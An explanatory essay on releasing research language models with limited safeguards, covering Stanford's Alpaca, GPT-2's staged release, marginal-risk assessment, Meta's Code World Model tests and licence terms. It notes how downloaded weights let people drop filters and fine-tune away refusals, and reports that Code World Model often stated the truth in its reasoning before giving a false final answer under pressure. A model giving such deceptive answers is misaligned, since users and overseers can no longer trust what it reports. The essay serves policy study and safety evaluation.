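# Releasing research language models with limited safeguards: licences, demos and user reports

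## What a research release is, and the Alpaca example

In a research release, developers publish a language model for study and state that it is not ready for general use. They usually attach restrictions. They may license the model only for academic or non-commercial work, let the public try it on a web page they run, and ask users to report bad behaviour. They hope researchers can study the model while it stays out of products and away from people who would misuse it. Whether this works depends largely on which parts of the model they release.

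### Weights, filters and control

A language model is a program that continues text. Meta (2023) described its model LLaMA as taking a sequence of words, predicting the next one, and repeating. The predictions depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) describes weights as values for the strength of the connections inside a neural network. The smallest LLaMA has about seven billion of them, hence its name, LLaMA 7B. The weights are stored in a file. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that the 7B file compresses to about four gigabytes and that people had already run the model, slowly, on a mobile phone.

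LLaMA was a base model, meaning it was trained only to continue text. Such models are awkward to use. As Willison pointed out, a user who wants a poem about pandas has to type something like "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model continue. Developers can address this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford computer scientist, told The Stanford Daily that fine-tuning on instructions makes a model more likely to produce completions that follow an instruction than ones that do not. Developers can also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

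A content filter is a separate program that checks the user's prompt or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It is not part of the model's weights, so a copy of the weights does not include it.

A developer can control a model it hosts, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. When the model runs on the developer's computers, every prompt and answer passes through them, so the developer can filter both, keep records, block a user, replace the model or switch it off. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a private machine, where the developer sees nothing. That person can leave out the filter, fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and pass copies on. The developer cannot recall the file and can rely only on the licence, which works only as far as people follow it or somebody enforces it.

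The term "open source" has a stricter meaning than its common use for any model people can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets conditions for AI in its *Open Source AI Definition*. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, which is a much weaker requirement. Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma are open-weight but don't meet the definition, as The Decoder reported. A research-only licence doesn't meet it either, however much else the developer publishes, because it restricts what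 people can use the model for.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA under a non-commercial licence and decided case by case which researchers could have it. On 13 March, five doctoral students and three faculty members at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in *Alpaca* that they wanted a model academics could use to study the faults of models such as ChatGPT, which invented facts, repeated stereotypes and produced toxic language. No model within academics' easy reach came close to closed ones such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

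To fine-tune LLaMA, the team needed thousands of instructions with good answers. Paying people to write them would have cost too much, so the team had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write them, using a method called self-instruct that other researchers had developed. The team started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, put a few of them into a prompt as samples, and asked the model for more. Asking for twenty new tasks at a time reduced the cost. The process produced about 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning then took three hours on eight A100 data-centre processors, which would have cost less than $100 from most cloud providers.

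The $600 figure covers only the last step of building Alpaca, because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA 7B on a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Hashimoto told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA.

For a first evaluation, the five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. The prompts came from a set that the self-instruct researchers had collected, with tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result and acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. Another limitation is that all five judges had helped build Alpaca.

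The same group published a larger comparison two months later. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare answers to 805 instructions. The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca's answer to that of text-davinci-003 in 40.7% of cases, and unmodified LLaMA 7B's in 6.5%. The earlier near-tie had therefore somewhat overstated Alpaca's quality, but the cheap fine-tuning had still made a very large difference. Both comparisons measured only which answer was judged better, not how often Alpaca would produce something harmful.

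The Stanford team gave examples of Alpaca's false statements but no error rates. Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974, and Taori and colleagues thought the model more prone to such errors than text-davinci-003. Alpaca could also write fluent misinformation. The team stated in the notes accompanying the code that they had not yet fine-tuned it to be safe and harmless.

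### Three reasons for an academic-only release

The announcement limited Alpaca to academic research and prohibited any commercial use. Taori and colleagues gave three reasons:

- LLaMA had a non-commercial licence, which Alpaca necessarily inherited.
- The training examples came from text-davinci-003, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from developing competing models.
- The team had not designed adequate safety measures, so Alpaca was not ready for general use.

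The first two were obligations to other companies. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed people to copy and adapt the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". Its restrictions, which also ruled out military and surveillance uses, extended to anything derived from the model. Stanford could not have licensed Alpaca for commercial use even if it had thought the model perfectly safe.

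OpenAI's rule was narrower in one way, since it restricted competition rather than all commercial use. On the day of the release, Willison quoted a version that applied to "foundation models or other large scale models" that compete with OpenAI. The terms dated one day later (OpenAI, 2023) banned using output to develop any competing model, whatever its scale. OpenAI's terms still include that ban. It was unclear at the time how much force the ban had. The Stanford Daily quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as calling a restriction on the commercial use of such imitations "a legal prospect that's never been tested".

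Only the third reason concerned Alpaca's own safety. Safety was indirectly part of the first, because Meta had chosen LLaMA's licence partly to "prevent misuse". OpenAI's rule protected OpenAI's business and would have applied equally to a harmless model. It is therefore hard to tell from this case what the Stanford team would have done with an unsafe model that carried no such restrictions. A ban on commercial use also only partly addresses the third reason, since a person can harass somebody or spread a false story without making money from it.

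The project's documents also gave conflicting licence terms, which made them harder to obey. A later version of the project's notes, copied by the software index ecosyste.ms, put the 52,000 examples under a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use, and stated that nobody should use models trained on them outside research. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* put code and data under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. The data sheet, Stanford's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, listed a different permissive licence, ODC-By, but included a warning against commercial use in competition with OpenAI.

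The word "open" caused similar confusion. Alpaca's demo screen called it an "Open-Source Instruction-Following Language Model". When an interviewer from The Sequence later called the release semi-open, Rohan Taori, the first-named author, corrected them, saying that Alpaca was "not actually open-source" because of its non-commercial licence.

### What came out, and with what protections

On the first day, Stanford published the 52,000 examples, the code that had generated them, the training recipe with its main settings, and a hosted demo. A stable version of the fine-tuning code had to wait until Hugging Face, whose software the team used, officially supported LLaMA, but the code was available by the time the demo closed. The team also held back the weights, intending to release them if Meta, LLaMA's creator, gave permission. It eventually released them in a form that was useful only to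 people who already had LLaMA.

So the missing permission, rather than safety work, delayed the weights. Taori and colleagues argued that releasing the weights would add little risk because such a simple recipe was already public. They accepted that the recipe itself could help bad actors build harmful models. But they thought it might also prompt quick defensive work, and that science would benefit from a standard model and dataset that different groups could study under the same conditions. They judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but did not quantify either.

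The demo was open to anyone on the internet, and the team considered it a separate risk because it could spread harmful content more widely and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. They added three safeguards. A content filter used OpenAI's moderation service to remove what OpenAI's usage policies defined as harmful. A watermark, a statistical trace in the wording of the answers, let others detect with some probability that a text came from Alpaca. The terms of use restricted visitors to non-commercial purposes that complied with LLaMA's licence.

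Taori and colleagues also encouraged visitors to report any concerning behaviour and new kinds of failure in the demo, so that the team could "better understand and mitigate these behaviors".

The Alpaca team acknowledged that people could get round the protections once the weights were released, or by training their own instruction-following model. The second route was open from the first day to anyone who had LLaMA, a few hundred dollars and some skill. The team still hoped that installing the protections would advance best practice and, in time, develop community norms for responsible release. They were hoping to influence other developers, which could happen even if the filter and the watermark never stopped any misuse of Alpaca. Evidence of that influence would have to come from later releases.

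### The closure, and what became of the flags

Stanford closed the demo on 21 March, eight days after the announcement, according to The Stanford Daily. In a statement, the team said the demo had mostly achieved its goal of making the research accessible, and also cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters".

Press coverage differed slightly from Stanford's account. AI Business' *That Was Fast* and Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* both mentioned hallucination, the confident invention of facts, in their headlines. Stanford's statement did not mention hallucination, which fits the stated reason poorly because a filter for harmful content is not designed to catch factual errors, such as a wrong capital city. Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no word on exactly what had gone wrong. Stanford did not explain what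 kind of material the filter had let through, or how much.

Closing the demo did little to withdraw Alpaca, because the data and code stayed online. By 2 April, The Stanford Daily reported, more than 2,400 people had copied the code repository. A former Stanford student had published a spin-off, Alpaca-LoRA, which could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that sold for $55. Alpaca-LoRA also had a live demo that Stanford could not shut down, hosted on Hugging Face's website.

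Stanford appears never to have published what users flagged. In the later version of the project's notes, the team thanks the community for its feedback but doesn't describe it. The team did use the demo's traffic to check whether a benchmark assembled from public datasets resembled what real people ask. In slides for a talk on AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues said they had collected about 300,000 queries but could not release them. They picked 200 instructions by hand from the demo's records and compared how eleven systems scored on these and on the benchmark. The two sets of scores agreed closely (r² = 0.97).

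This was a useful result of the demo, and other researchers could use the benchmark. But when Dubois and colleagues chose the 200 instructions, they left out toxic and unsafe questions and any that contained personal information. That was reasonable for a test of general helpfulness, but it removed the material most relevant to the model's safety. The paper does not give the number of flags, a breakdown by type or any fault that the team corrected because of one. Neither does the announcement post from Stanford CRFM (2023), the centre behind both projects. Taori described AlpacaFarm to The Sequence as "the completion arc for Alpaca", so a later account seems unlikely. Privacy and the demo's terms of use explain why the team did not release the conversations, but they would not have prevented it from publishing a table of totals.

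Some of these measures were hard to check, and others could work only if somebody acted on them. The filter is the easiest to judge, since a person with the demo's records could count the harmful answers that got past it. A company that ignores a research-only licence has no reason to admit it, so a lack of reported violations would not show that companies were complying. The watermark could help only if somebody ran the detector on a suspicious text, and Stanford did not specify in the announcement who would do this. The flags could help only if somebody read them and then changed something, and any change Stanford made to its own model would not have reached the copies that other people were already running.

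## Deciding which parts to release and what to test first

Stanford published Alpaca's training data and code, ran a demo for eight days and held back the weights. The demo was the only part of the first day's release that Stanford could take back. A developer therefore has to decide what to publish, and test the model, before anyone can download anything.

### What each part allows

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study a model more thoroughly but give its developer less control over how people use it. In Solaiman's terms, a downloadable model comes with its weights but lacks some other part, such as the training data, while a fully open model comes with every part.

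For a research release, the main parts differ as follows:

| Part | What a researcher can study | What a misuser can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method and the developer's own results | Copy the method, given skill, data and computers | No |
| Hosted access | The model's answers to chosen prompts | Produce harmful text that the filter misses; collect answers to train another model | Yes, except for answers people have saved |
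| Training data | What the model learned from, including sources of bias | Train another model on it | Not from people who have copied it |
| Training code | The exact procedure, and the effect of changing it | Repeat the training with less skill and effort | Not from people who have copied it |
| Weights | The model's inner workings and its response to fine-tuning | Run it unobserved, remove its refusals, pass on copies | Not from people who have copied them |

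The order is only approximate. Stanford used hosted access to text-davinci-003 to write Alpaca's training examples, so a model that never leaves its developer's computers can still help outsiders build an imitation. An API falls between a demo and a download. The developer can let researchers run large experiments, or even fine-tune the model, while tracking users and limiting how many requests they send.

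Researchers also need different parts for different work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that weights alone are not enough to find out how a model picks up and amplifies bias, because researchers have to compare the model with its training data. They also need the data to check whether test questions leaked into the training set and inflated the scores. With the weights, they can study a model's internal workings, or simulate toxic speech that a hosted service would block. The permanence of published weights makes them risky to release, but it also lets researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire their hosted models.

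"Research release" is also a formal category in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The Partnership on AI (2023), a non-profit with members from industry, universities, civil society and the media, published the guidance for developers that October. It still listed research release as one of four release types in July 2026, although the latest post in the organisation's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* series dates from November 2024. A release may belong in the category if it is meant to show research, such as a demo or a fine-tuned version of an existing model. It may also belong there if commercial use would need significant further work, or if the model is weaker and less robust than commercial equivalents.

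Alpaca meets all three criteria, as do many models whose weights anyone can download, which the Partnership on AI classes as "open access". These criteria describe a model's purpose and how finished it is, so a developer still has to work out separately what somebody could do with each part.

### GPT-2 and staged release

A developer can also spread a release over time. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

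OpenAI announced in August that four research institutions were examining the unreleased full GPT-2 model as well as the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, when a person picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then write propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a deployed detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

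OpenAI released the full model even though none of these results was reassuring. It reported at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also cited another Cornell survey, in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI considered the increase small enough to make release more acceptable. By August it had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so further delay would have held back a model that others could already make.

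The lack of observed misuse was weak evidence because OpenAI could not see what people did with the downloaded versions, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Staging the release did produce research that would otherwise have come only after the full release. But a staged release works only while the developer can keep the unreleased weights secure. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with hosted access, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

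### Marginal risk

OpenAI justified its last step partly by comparing the full model with what was already public. Kapoor and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a method. They defined marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, or older technologies such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

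1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats, one of which was the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long done this with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, non-experts could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Several cases had already caused harm. Social media platforms could take images down, but the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops,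 so nobody could stop their spread. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

The other threat was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk low in February 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. An assessment of marginal risk can go out of date quickly, so it should state when it was made.

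Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that these six were not necessarily flawed, but were not enough on their own to show that open models increase the risk. Even a complete assessment doesn't settle whether to release a model, because the method doesn't provide a way to weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

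### Does a public recipe make the weights harmless?

Taori and colleagues at Stanford argued that, since they were publishing such a simple recipe for Alpaca, releasing the data, code and weights as well would add "minimal further risk".

This was largely true for a skilled person with access to LLaMA and about $600, who could make an equivalent model in a few days at most. Other people would gain much more from finished weights, because they could skip the training. Kapoor and colleagues observed this with image models, where fine-tuning took some expertise but using the result took very little. With Alpaca too, fine-tuning was the step an unskilled user could not have carried out.

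Withholding the weights would not have kept such users out for long, though. Alpaca-LoRA, the spin-off with its own live demo, appeared within three weeks. One skilled person can do the work for everyone else, so the weights may have added little once the recipe was public. But the recipe was public because the Stanford team had published it, so this argument can't justify publishing the recipe, which the team defended by pointing to the benefits for research.

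The argument also depends on the recipe being cheap to follow, and Alpaca's was cheap only because Meta had already trained the base model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models from scratch would cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. Releasing the weights of a base model like that saves others the millions they would have to spend if they had only the recipe.

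If every developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the last one, the total risk can keep rising even though each release may look harmless. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, and it scored 6.07 for credibility in the Cornell survey. The next version scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model, although it scored 0.84 points above the May version.

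One remedy is to keep a fixed point of comparison. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones, so a developer could report what a model adds both to today's open models and to a world without open models. A stricter remedy is to release a model only if it is no more capable than the best open model already available, so that no single release can raise the maximum capability of open models. Meta used roughly this approach for a research model in 2025.

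### Meta's tests of Code World Model

On 24 September 2025, Meta published Code World Model (CWM), a model with 32 billion parameters for research on writing software (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, *CWM*, 2025). Meta trained it partly on records of what programs do as they run, so that it could learn to predict the effects of code. Meta released weights from three stages of training for other researchers to build on.

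*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that Meta ran first. They covered two areas that Meta's policy on catastrophic risks singles out: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. The scenarios of concern included an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and the spread of biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill. Song and colleagues compared CWM with three open-weight models already public: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

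For the hacking tests, Song and colleagues gave each model a command line and the programming language Python. A model had ten attempts at each challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded. The biology tests consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions, many about fixing laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. These are some of the results:

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
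|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges (Cybench) | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Attacks on compiled programs | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |

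CWM did not come top in any of these. In a further test, none of the four models took over any of the ten practice machines, even though they were told the types of flaw to look for and given the answer to each step they missed. Song and colleagues concluded that CWM fell within the "moderate" level of Meta's policy and was unlikely to add to the risks already present, and Meta released it on that basis.

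The numbers support the claim that CWM was roughly level with existing open models, or weaker, but they don't show that it was harmless. All four models scored above the human expert baseline of 22% on the virology test, though CWM's lead was well within the margin of error and gpt-oss-120b's was not. If existing open models already score that high, a new model can match them and still be capable of helping somebody do harm.

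CWM was also much smaller than Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, so it needed less memory and more people could run it on their own machines. Song and colleagues compared the models' capabilities but not how easily a misuser could run them. They acknowledged that simple tools may have understated the models' hacking ability and that the practice networks lacked the active defences of a real company. Their assessment did not cover spam, fraud or disinformation, which the Alpaca team had worried its demo could be used for.

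Meta also tested whether CWM would mislead its users. It used MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict what it appears to know. In cases where the testers could establish what the model knew, CWM's final answers avoided contradicting it 44.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, 48.4% for Qwen3-Coder and 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. CWM's score rose to 55.5% when the testers also counted its written reasoning, because it often stated the truth there before giving a false answer. Instructing CWM to reason explicitly about conflicts between honesty and the user's request raised its final-answer score to about 57%.

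Song and colleagues described CWM's honesty as comparable to most open models', though it scored lowest of the four models on final answers. This did not prevent the release, because that decision depended on catastrophic risks. They also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction. They reported nothing concerning but withheld the results because they considered the research too immature to interpret.

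The most serious gap is that Meta did not test CWM after malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals or improve its harmful abilities. Song and colleagues explained that they assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption does not fit an open-weight release, because one expert can retrain the model and share the result with people who lack that skill, as Alpaca-LoRA showed. Meta's decision to publish weights from earlier stages of training may also have made retraining easier.

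The omission may not have changed the conclusion, because misusers could also fine-tune the three comparison models, and CWM might still have performed no better than them. But models can respond differently to the same training, and Meta had no measurements of this. Some of the hacking results might have changed, since models sometimes described an attack in general terms instead of attempting it. Song and colleagues thought safety training might have caused this.

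Such tests were feasible. Song and colleagues cited OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, released the month before, as an example of a developer exploring malicious fine-tuning, and said they intended to do the same. The Middlebury researchers had done a simple version with GPT-2 in 2019. The Partnership on AI recommends checking whether fine-tuning can undo safety features even in narrow, openly released models, which it considers less risky than general-purpose ones.

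### How far open models trail closed ones

Meta's method depends on what other developers have already released, which changes every few months. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 analysis treated an open model as having caught up once its score was no longer significantly worse. If it had to score strictly higher, the lag was six months. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

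Estimates for hacking are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model of June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, released that February. It was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The three organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not necessarily mean the gap had widened.

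As the best open models improve, a comparison with them becomes easier to pass. Under this method, the least cautious developer of a strong open model sets the limit for everyone else. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. A developer who repeated Meta's method that month could have published a model almost 11 points more capable than gpt-oss-120b and still reported no added risk. That gap is larger than the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about 8 points.

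Closed models are a poor baseline for this comparison, even though the public can already use them, because hosted models have safeguards that, as AISI noted, a developer loses for good once the weights are public. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Open models can also make a given ability cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at advertised prices.

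The developer of the strongest open model can't rely on Meta's argument, since no stronger open model exists. Z.ai was in this position with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had warned of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. GPT-2's staged release had taken nine months. Two weeks may be enough to rerun a set of tests or train in more refusals, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals out. Solaiman estimates that research on a model's wider social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

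## Choosing and writing the licence

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer has only the licence to rely on. The licence permits them to copy and use the model on certain terms, and the developer can usually withdraw permission from anyone who breaks those terms. Four kinds of terms are common, and many licences combine them.

### Four kinds of terms

A research-only licence allows people to study the model and forbids other uses. A non-commercial licence forbids use for profit but may allow anything else. Behavioural-use clauses forbid particular harms, such as harassment or disinformation, whether or not anyone profits. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little more than credit and a copy of the legal notices.

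| Terms | Harm they could prevent | Whose plans they change | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only | Use in products before the model is ready; any misuse that is plainly not research | Companies, and anyone who wants a tool to use | Charities and hobbyists cannot use the model for everyday work; company researchers may not know what counts as research |
| Non-commercial | Use in paid products, including unsafe ones | Companies | Start-ups cannot build on the model; mixed cases, such as a university project with an industrial sponsor, are unclear |
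| Behavioural-use | The harms on the list | Anyone planning a listed use, paid or unpaid | Users have to read the list, interpret it and pass it on; some safety research may break it |
| Permissive | None | Almost nobody | Very little |

A ban on commercial use, like Alpaca's, does not by itself forbid harmful non-commercial use, such as writing threats to a neighbour. A research-only licence forbids the threats, but it also prevents a retired teacher from using the model to write quizzes. Only a behavioural-use clause forbids the threats and still allows the quizzes.

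A licence in principle binds everyone who accepts it, but a company with customers and a legal department has reasons to obey even a doubtful term, while an anonymous harasser has little reason to. Research-only and non-commercial terms therefore work best against careless commercial use. That is a real risk with an unfinished model, but it wasn't the main danger the Alpaca team described.

The argument for behavioural-use clauses is that they let developers release their work while restricting how it is used. Without them, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), developers often have to choose between releasing their work with no restrictions and not releasing it at all.

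### The Code World Model licence

Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025) sets research-only, non-commercial and behavioural-use terms for Code World Model (CWM). It has eight numbered sections and an acceptable use policy. A user accepts the licence by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model.

The licence's central term, "Noncommercial Research Uses", means noncommercial research uses related to "research, development, education, processing, or analysis" that are "not primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The word "primarily" seems to leave room for a salaried researcher, or for a company laboratory that publishes its findings. But a later clause, which omits "primarily", forbids using the model "in connection with any commercial uses". A company that studied CWM's mistakes and later used what it learned to improve a product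 might satisfy the definition and still break the later clause.

The same clause covers the model's outputs. CWM writes code, so a programmer who pasted even a small bug fix from it into software their employer sells would break the licence.

Meta's redistribution terms for CWM are fairly generous. The company chose who could have LLaMA, but anyone who has CWM may pass it on, modified or not, as long as they do so under the same agreement and include a copy of it. Users own their modifications but cannot sell them, because the ban on commercial use still applies. Researchers who publish results must acknowledge that they used CWM.

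The acceptable use policy has four parts:

- The first covers illegal and abusive conduct, including harassment, discrimination, malicious code and the unlicensed practice of law or medicine.
- Part two deals with activities that risk death or injury, such as military uses, weapons and the operation of critical infrastructure.
- Deception comes third: fraud, disinformation, spam, fake reviews, and passing off the model's output as human work.
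- The last part forbids users to hide known dangers of the model from the people they offer it to.

Users must not do these things or "allow others" to do them. Anyone who runs a public demo of CWM might therefore be responsible for what visitors do with it.

The policy contains no exception for safety research. An outside researcher who repeated the hacking tests Meta ran on this code-writing model before its release would arguably break the policy's ban on malicious code. A developer who wants independent checks could avoid this problem by expressly allowing good-faith tests of whether the model can do the prohibited things.

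Meta can end the agreement if a user breaks any term, without giving warning or time to fix the breach. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. The agreement also ends automatically for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes their intellectual property. Meta says it does not process any information about how people use CWM, so it would have to hear of a violation before it could end the agreement, and it could not check whether the user had then deleted the model. The policy includes a link for reporting violations.

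Meta may also change the terms at any time, if they stay "similar in spirit". Changes take effect immediately, and continued use counts as agreement. This is a problem for research, because a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment years later may have to do so under different terms.

### How restrictions pass down

Alpaca inherited its ban on commercial use from LLaMA, and a fine-tuned version of CWM would inherit one in the same way. Each person who shares the model must impose the original terms on the recipient, including the requirement to pass them on.

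Licence terms can also affect a new model through its training data, because many developers restrict what customers may do with a model's output. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) examines whether such terms are enforceable and collects examples. It reports that the terms of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open-weight image generator, forbade using its output to create or improve any other foundational generative model. Meta's terms for Llama 2 similarly forbade using its output to improve any other large language model. Meta lifted that rule for Llama 3.1 but required developers who build on the model to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

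Restrictions on a model's output are weaker than restrictions on its weights. A model trained on another model's answers doesn't contain a copy of that model's weights, so the restriction depends entirely on the promise made by the person who collected the answers. As Henderson and Lemley point out, if that person posts the answers online, a stranger who trains on them has made no such promise. For example, the Stanford team agreed to OpenAI's terms when it generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples, but someone who only downloaded the examples had not agreed to those terms. Stanford did attach restrictions of its own.

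A model can inherit licence terms from several sources. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other developers' smaller models on answers from its own model. These come under both the MIT licence and the licence of whichever model DeepSeek started from. Anyone building on such a model is safest following the strictest terms that apply.

Sometimes no choice satisfies every set of terms. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require people to share modified versions under the same terms and add no further restrictions, so developers cannot add a list of forbidden uses. It may also be impossible to find out which terms apply. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, observe that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models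 shaped theirs. They were mainly concerned that users cannot tell where a model's safety behaviour comes from, but without this information users also cannot know whose licence they might be breaking.

### What developers choose

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues ran a website that generates licences with behavioural-use clauses, which they describe in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). Visitors chose a research-only, proprietary or open licence and said whether it was for a model, source code or an application. Each licence had 10 compulsory clauses, and visitors could add any of 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, visitors made 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. Research-only was the most popular type. More than half of the licences covered a model and nearly half source code.

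This is weak evidence of what developers in general want, since people who visit a website for restrictive licences have already decided on restrictions. It does show that many of them saw no need to choose between research-only terms and behavioural-use clauses, because every research-only licence from the tool also had behavioural-use clauses.

McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. More than 60% had no licence, and roughly 650,000 had one. Licences with behavioural-use clauses accounted for 12.1%, and open-source licences, such as MIT, Apache and GPL, for 61.5%. These must be percentages of the licensed models, since 61.5% of all 1.7 million would be more than the number with a licence. Behavioural-use clauses therefore applied to about 79,000 models, or less than 5% of the total.

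McDuff and colleagues describe the use of behavioural-use clauses as growing. The number of models with these clauses probably is growing, but the share may not be. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. If both studies calculated it in the same way, it has since fallen. Some developers have also switched licence types. DeepSeek put behavioural-use clauses on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back again.

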